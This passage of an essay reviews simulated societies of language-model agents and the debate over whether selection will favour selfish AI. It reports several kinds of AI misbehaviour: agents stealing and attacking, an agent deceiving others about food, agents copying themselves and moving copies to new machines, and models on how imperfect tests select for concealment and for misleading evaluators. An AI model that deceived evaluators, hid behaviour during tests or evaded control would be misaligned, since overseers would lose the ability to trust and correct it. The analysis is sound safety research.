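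These totals partly reflect how long the agents lived. At 7 units per turn, the game ended after 20 turns and 201 actions, of which 9% were attacks. At 2 units, it lasted 60 turns and 648 actions, of which about 12% were attacks. Attacks per action therefore fell much less than the total number of attacks did. Pasichnyk ran every level except the lowest only once, so the peak in trading could also be due to chance.

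In another run, agents could breed and send messages, and none attacked. Pasichnyk attributes the lack of attacks to competition for mates, but this run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and different actions. Children inherited a mutated average of their parents' physical traits, such as strength and speed, but no strategy. Only three children were born, too few for selection to have removed aggression.

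Pasichnyk calls the model's training a form of "genetic memory". The comparison fits in that training shapes an agent's behaviour before its life begins. But all the agents had the same training, so it gave selection no differences to act on.

In *The Energy Society* (2026), every token (a unit of text) that an agent reads or writes uses up part of a limited budget, and an agent that exhausts its budget stops operating. Agents advise one another each day on what to do, and some give self-serving advice when they compete. *Draining the Energy Commons* reports that in GovSim, a separate test, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

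Hoarding has received less attention than attacks and trades. Pasichnyk mentions it but gives no count. Masumori and Ikegami found that some agents stored far more than 150 units before reproducing, but did not record whether the surplus left other agents hungry.

### Different models, different towns

The company Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Agents had to earn a currency to stay alive, could propose and vote on laws, and could also steal, attack and commit arson. The results below come from two articles on a Chinese news site, Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026) and Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026):

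| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead within 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within 7 days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | 3 |

The agents had memories but no offspring, so the differences between towns did not evolve there. With only one town per model, a few early events could also have had large effects. Huxiu reports that Claude agents in the mixed town took up theft and intimidation. These agents changed within their own lifetimes, in response to their neighbours or circumstances.

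Results like these can go out of date with the next model, so GPT-4o's attacks in 2025 are poor evidence of what a current model would do. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's models. The final OpenAI rate matches that of GPT-5 Nano, a small model, so size may explain part of the fall.

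### TerraLingua's inherited personalities

TerraLingua, which researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin released in March 2026, gives children something to inherit. Twenty agents start with 50 units of energy each on a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges join. An agent loses 1 unit per step and dies when it runs out or reaches the age of 100 steps. It can eat, give energy to neighbours or take it from them, have a child without a partner, and leave written notes, called artifacts, that others can read and edit.

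Each agent's prompt lists eight personality scores, including honesty, agreeableness, dominance and the drive to reproduce. Most range from −1 to 1. A child receives its parent's scores, and each has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. Artifacts are a second form of inheritance, available to any agent that finds them. All agents run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers ran eight versions of the world with five random seeds each, for up to 3,000 steps.

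Populations in the standard version lasted 1,671 steps on average. Agents shared energy in every version, usually more often than they behaved selfishly. Antagonistic acts were rare, which *TerraLingua* attributes partly to training that makes models cooperative. Some agents did deceive others. One left a note warning that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep the path clear for itself.

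Artifacts changed how agents treated each other. Agents that could write notes but not read them were the least altruistic and most aggressive, with about 12 cases of aggression per 100 agents. These counts come from logs labelled by another model, Claude. Yet these agents' populations lasted longest, at 2,251 steps on average, so more cooperation did not mean longer survival. The researchers suggest that agents with less to read made steadier decisions. When prompts encouraged creativity, agents wrote many notes but neglected food and children, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average.

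No agent lives beyond 100 steps, so a population that lasts 1,671 steps needs at least 17 generations. That is enough time for selection to act, particularly on the drive to reproduce. But over 17 births, random changes alone would typically move a score by about 0.9 if it had no limits, which is nearly half the width of the range from −1 to 1. Attributing a rise in average dominance or aggression to selection would therefore require a comparison with runs in which parents were chosen at random. The study's main results concern behaviour and artifacts rather than how these scores changed.

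### OpenLife's agents on the internet

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, June 2026) describes six agents that had spent about twelve weeks on the real internet. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B. The agents could write code, post online and use payment services. Each model call drew on the agent's budget, and an agent that ran out was counted as dead.

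Each agent wrote files about its past, aims and identity, which the program added to the agent's prompt whenever it woke. An agent named sami left a greeting for "the next self who wakes up". The agents did not reproduce, so inheritance occurred only between sessions of the same agent. There was no selection among them because no agent's files spread at the expense of another's.

None of the agents earned enough to keep itself running. Each began with $600, and from 9 May the researchers gave them $15 a day. Around day 85, sami sold a book of its essays for $5, equal to eight hours of that allowance. The agents also worked out ways to vouch for one another's identity and to move a copy of an agent whose computer had failed. Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation or attempts to escape containment, though people monitored the agents and could stop them.

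The six agents in OpenLife became much more active on their own initiative during the experiment. But in late April the researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and had begun telling the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this change from behaviour that emerged by itself. Starting two copies of each agent from the same files, one with the old instructions and one with the new, would separate them. The experiment also had only one group of agents, and other things changed while it ran.

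### Passing strategies between generations

Other experiments left out most of the physical world and focused on inheritance. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had 12 agents at a time play a game in which every unit an agent gave away became two units for the recipient. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

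Donations rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while average resources declined in all five with GPT-4o. Selection is only one possible reason for these changes. Suppose agents donate 50% of their resources on average, the surviving half donate 52%, and the newcomers write strategies that donate 60%. The next generation would then donate 56% on average. Of that 6-point rise, 2 points would come from selection and 4 from the model's own tendency when rewriting strategies. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of such a bias, since Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors and GPT-4o's were often less so. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could work out a good strategy without selection.

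In some studies, agents copy strategies from a fixed list and do not rewrite them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), less successful agents imitate the model and general attitude of more successful ones, then draw a strategy from a set written beforehand. The researchers ran the 2,000-generation simulation 100 times for each game and group size. Selection can make the existing strategies more common but does not produce new ones. The same is true of the moral types that the researchers assigned in *Why Are We Moral?*.

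### A comparison without selection

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran the comparison that the donation game lacked. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by writing a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

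In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, agents paid no fine for mistakes but paid 1 unit per token written, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The neutral version had no money, and the program chose both parents and victims at random. Each version had ten runs.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round |
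|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection probably caused only part of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the first market, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, where parents were random. The neutral rise apparently occurred because the model tended to write more elaborate instructions. It was not statistically significant, but the difference in final accuracy between the selected agents (94%) and the neutral agents (67%) was. In the second market, the drop from 37% to 10% under selection understates the effect of selection, because neutral agents ended at 67%.

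The neutral runs replaced two agents per round, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines, so their prompts were rewritten more. Accuracy may therefore have risen more in the neutral runs than it would have in that market without selection.

Agents never learned the payment rules or their results, so they could not have planned for them. Pilgrim and colleagues can therefore credit selection with spreading prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" where tokens cost money. The ability to do arithmetic step by step still came from the model's training, and selection changed how many agents had instructions that used it.

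An experimenter could use the same method to test whether selection favours aggression in a survival world. The founders' attacks would show what the model and prompt produce before selection. The experimenter would then run the world normally and replay it without selection, as Yaeger and colleagues did in Polyworld. If attacks became equally common in both, the cause could be rewriting, chance, or notes that agents had left for one another. If attacks rose more in the normal runs across many seeds, that would be evidence that selection had favoured aggression.

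## Evolved neural agents or self-copying code as a model of AI

Language-model agents respond to their surroundings through a neural network, as Polyworld's agents do, and a computer can copy them exactly, as it can Tierra's programs. Someone who thinks of AI as self-copying code will worry mostly about programs that multiply, while someone who thinks of it as a population of evolved agents will worry about behaviour that nobody chose.

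### Seven points of comparison

| | Tierra's programs | Polyworld-type agents | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited material | the program's own instructions | a genome that describes a network | weights, prompts, code, training data and design ideas |
| Who copies it | the program, sometimes using a neighbour's code | the simulator, when agents breed | mostly developers and users |
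| Source of variation | random bit flips and copying errors | random mutation, often with mixing of two parents' genes | gradient training, redesign and rewritten prompts |
| What decides which variants persist | speed of copying, errors and age | energy, survival and often mates | tests, release decisions, users' choices and running costs |
| Learning within a lifetime | none | in some worlds, including Polyworld | mostly through notes and conversation, with fixed weights |
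| How behaviour arises | a processor runs the inherited instructions | a network turns what the agent senses into actions | a network turns text and other input into text and actions |
| How one exploits another | runs its copying code or takes over its processor | attacks it, eats its food or misleads it | misleads it in text or uses up a shared budget |

In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' grid world, every child differs slightly from its parent, whereas a copied model file is normally identical to the original, so copying alone gives selection no differences to act on. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection because the viruses multiply at different rates but don't mutate. New variants of an AI system appear when somebody trains it, redesigns it or gives it new instructions.

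A new AI model can also combine ideas from many earlier ones, including competitors' models, whereas a Tierran program has one parent and a Polyworld agent usually has two. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less as this borrowing increases. For example, if every company adopts a rival's training method, the method spreads without anyone's models dying out.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats gradient training as a strong, highly directed kind of selection that acts on a network's random starting weights and strengthens the patterns that reduce its errors. The comparison is loose because training changes one network step by step, without rival networks that reproduce or die, and because the algorithm calculates which way to change each weight, which mutation cannot do.

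Most language models keep the same weights while people use them, but an agent can still learn by keeping notes or rewriting its instructions. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes agents that revise their prompts, memory and tools, and sometimes their weights, though most attempts at self-improvement level off quickly. Another agent can start from the revised text, so what one agent learns can pass directly to its successors, which never happens in Polyworld.

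### The case for neural agents

Evolved neural agents are a better model than self-copying code of where an AI system's behaviour comes from. Ray could trace a parasite in Tierra to one flipped bit and say which instructions it had stopped copying. In a neural network, behaviour depends on thousands of weights, or billions in a language model, and researchers can rarely trace it to a single weight.

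A network's behaviour also depends on what it senses. A Polyworld agent that fights only when attacked looks peaceful the rest of the time. Similarly, a language model that behaves well in every test may behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover. A Tierran program has no senses, so Ray could learn most of what it did by running it beside a few other programs.

Some later grid worlds are better models of AI than Polyworld, where the genome describes a network's wiring but the connection weights are set at random. In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' world, a child inherits its parent's weights with small changes, much as a customised language model starts from the weights of a general one.

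The analogy is weaker as an explanation of why an agent attacks or shares, because a language model can do either even if no ancestor benefited from doing so.

### The case for self-copying code

Tierra is the better model of how AI spreads, because anyone who has a model's file can copy it exactly, whereas a Polyworld agent has to gather energy and find a mate to reproduce.

Parasites in Tierra reproduced by using their hosts' copying code. A prompt also depends on shared machinery, because it does nothing until a model processes it. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, only prompts competed. Where tokens cost money, prompts that led to short answers took over, as short programs did in Tierra when all programs got equal processor time. Both kinds of winner had lost an ability, since the parasites could no longer copy themselves alone and agents with the winning prompts usually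 got the arithmetic wrong.

Something that spreads can do harm without being intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers computer viruses the closest counterpart to AI that reproduces out of control. Some change their own code to avoid detection, yet decades of competition with antivirus software have produced no catastrophe. That record is fair evidence about simple malware, but weaker for agents that could devise new attacks.

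### Selection by developers and users

Both models leave out the people who decide what an AI system is for. Developers train a system by gradient descent, test it and choose whether to release it. Users then choose among the released systems, and those that attract too few users or cost too much to run disappear. Nobody plays either role in Tierra or in a self-sustaining Polyworld population. The closest parallel in the older experiments is a fitness function, such as the score that Floreano and colleagues gave robots for finding food, but many people judge AI systems, and they want different things.

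*Instrumental succession* argues that people too readily expect AI to behave like a living thing. Natural selection gave organisms goals that serve reproduction, whereas AI systems are engineered. If this argument is right, evolved agents are a misleading model of AI for the same reason that animals are.

It is also unclear what counts as one AI agent. In most simulated worlds, an agent is one network with one store of energy, but the researcher Eric Drexler, quoted by Boudry in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that a single AI system may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting unit uniting them. Drexler writes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

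People still apply selection when they choose which models to keep, even if they don't think of it that way. The dispute is about which traits their choices favour.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI systems with harmful traits, even if nobody wants them. The argument builds on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three because companies and users adapt models to different purposes, developers reuse designs and data from earlier models, and people adopt some models more widely than others. Models don't have to reproduce to meet the second condition, since developers can imitate earlier ones.

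A system is "selfish" here if it behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, a company is more likely to keep an AI system that has become part of its daily operations than one it can easily switch off, whatever either system was designed to do. Similarly, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and may earn more for its owner. Hendrycks thinks competition will push companies to use such agents and check them less, because more careful companies will lose business.

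Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms behind altruism in animals would protect people. An AI system gains by returning favours only while people have something useful to offer it. Kin selection would favour helping similar AI systems rather than people, who share almost no inherited information with them.

Under Hamilton's rule, however, how much AI systems would help one another depends on the whole population, because relatedness measures how much more alike two agents are than a pair drawn at random. Copies of one model are closely related in a market with many different models. But if every agent is the same, two copies are no more alike than any other pair, and selection has no differences to act on.

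In an appendix, Hendrycks rejects the distinction between natural and artificial selection. Developers are nominally in control, but they often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. To argue that this selection is weak, an opponent would have to show that AI adapts slowly, that there will be few different agents, and that they will face little competition.

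### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who selects or for what. Dog breeding meets all three, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will occur, but a narrower one, blind selection in the wild, to predict what it will produce.

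Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. AI is domesticated as long as people decide which systems to copy and which to discard. If AI systems reproduced and competed without supervision, they would be feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either, because people can select for harmful traits. Some breeders selected dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

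Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, citing aviation and nuclear power. Both became safer under commercial pressure because customers and regulators demanded it. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has a far wider range of uses and is harder to understand. Unlike airline passengers, who hear about crashes, AI users may never find out that a persuasive answer was false, in which case they can't punish the company that supplied it.

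An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could explain the selfishness only if it built up over many generations without developers responding effectively.

### One trait under two kinds of selection

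Suppose some agents in a simulated world inherit a tendency to take energy from their neighbours. These takers make up 1% of the population. If *p* is their share and *w* is the number of offspring a taker leaves for each one that another agent leaves, their share in the next generation is

*p*(next) = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Under survival-based selection, the extra energy might give takers 10% more offspring, so *w* is 1.1. They then become a majority within 50 generations.

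Now suppose a developer tests every agent before it breeds, and discards 80% of the takers but none of the others. Only 20% of takers can then breed, so *w* falls to 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22. The takers' share drops from 1% to about 0.2% in one generation, and to about one in 190,000 after five. Taking energy brings the same gain as before, but it no longer leads to more offspring.

| Selection | *w* | Takers after 50 generations | Takers after 100 generations |
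|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 1.1 | 54% | 99% |
| A test that catches 80% of takers | 0.22 | practically none | practically none |
| A test that catches 5% of takers | 1.045 | 8% | 45% |

The test only has to catch more than one taker in eleven to bring *w* below 1. But testing may have to continue indefinitely, because mutation can bring the trait back. If one in 1,000 children of ordinary agents is born a taker through mutation, takers settle at about 0.13% of newborns even with the 80% test.

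The same test can fail if takers differ in when they take. Suppose a mutation makes some takers leave their neighbours alone whenever they see a feature of the test, so that the test catches only 5% of them. Their share then grows as in the last row, while the takers without the mutation disappear. Random variation and an imperfect test can therefore produce concealment without any agent understanding the test or planning to deceive, which weakens the charge of circularity.

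The example also supports Boudry and Friederich's point about time, because hidden takers need about 100 generations to approach half the population, and the developer could improve the test long before then. The constant 10% advantage is a simplification, since takers may do worse once most of their neighbours take energy too.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, made a similar distinction. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without that control. But the three think the comparison with animal breeding is too reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI for greater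 cognitive ability, which may help it escape control. Imperfect control also favours AI that evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues therefore want people to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

Boudry answers that an AI can become more capable without developing a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But chess is a weak precedent for language-model agents. A chess program can only choose moves, so playing better gives it no influence over the people who test it, whereas language-model agents write code and talk to the people who judge them.

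The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues note that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, an online platform may favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters, and hostile users may favour versions that are better at attacks. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry compares the many people selecting AI to the thousands of independent breeders who produced different kinds of dog, and argues that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same selfish direction.

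Variety makes a single outcome less likely, but it also raises the chance that somebody will select for something harmful. Boudry attributes any such harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. That distinction may help decide who is responsible, but a model that people selected for evading filters will still evade them.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this but points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. AI's larger scale makes this precedent less reassuring. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of finding no failures. Ten million uses would then produce about 1,000 failures, all from copies of the same model.

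Boudry also denies that present models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, whereas a released model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is true of a single conversation, but less clearly of a series of models. Boudry says elsewhere that commercial pressure has made AI obedient to the point of flattery. If users prefer a model that flatters them, and its developer trains the next one to do the same, misleading behaviour has helped shape the next model.

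Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. This ability could make uncontrolled evolution possible, although it did not evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply. They want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system can evolve enough to need special controls.

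### When AI designs its successors

Developers may keep control of selection while AI takes over more of the design work. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) writes that AI already plays a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry sees it as breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

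Harris's model separates the two roles in the same way, with AI systems proposing their successors and people deciding how much computing power each one gets. Random mutation makes small changes that later mutations can roughly reverse, but a designed successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier program.

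Fitness may not rise in this model, because an AI system might design a worse successor, which might design an even worse one. Long-term success depends on how well a system's descendants do over many generations, measured by the geometric mean. A line that doubles and halves in alternate generations ends up where it started, so a line that grows by 10% every generation overtakes it. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a lasting line of successors like itself.

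High fitness may not be good for people. Suppose human evaluators give each system computing power according to how useful it seems. An honest system is worth 8 points and is scored 8. A second system is also worth 8 but misleads the evaluators into scoring it 11. If each lineage's computing power grows in proportion to its score, the misleading lineage has about 24 times as much as the honest one after ten generations. A third system, worth only 7 but misleadingly scored 10, also outgrows the honest one, though not the second. Harris concludes that selection favours capability and deception together whenever deception adds to fitness in this way.

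The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its systems can't adjust their designs in response to how people behave. Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for misleading an evaluator.

An objective measure can still favour the wrong trait. Token counts are objective, but when Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for the tokens they wrote, accuracy collapsed along with token use. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selection against long answers also removed most of the correct ones. In 8 of the 10 runs with this charge, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which happened in none of the runs without selection. Customers who checked the answers would have stopped paying for them, but Pilgrim and colleagues note that in some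 fields nobody can check, or nobody does.
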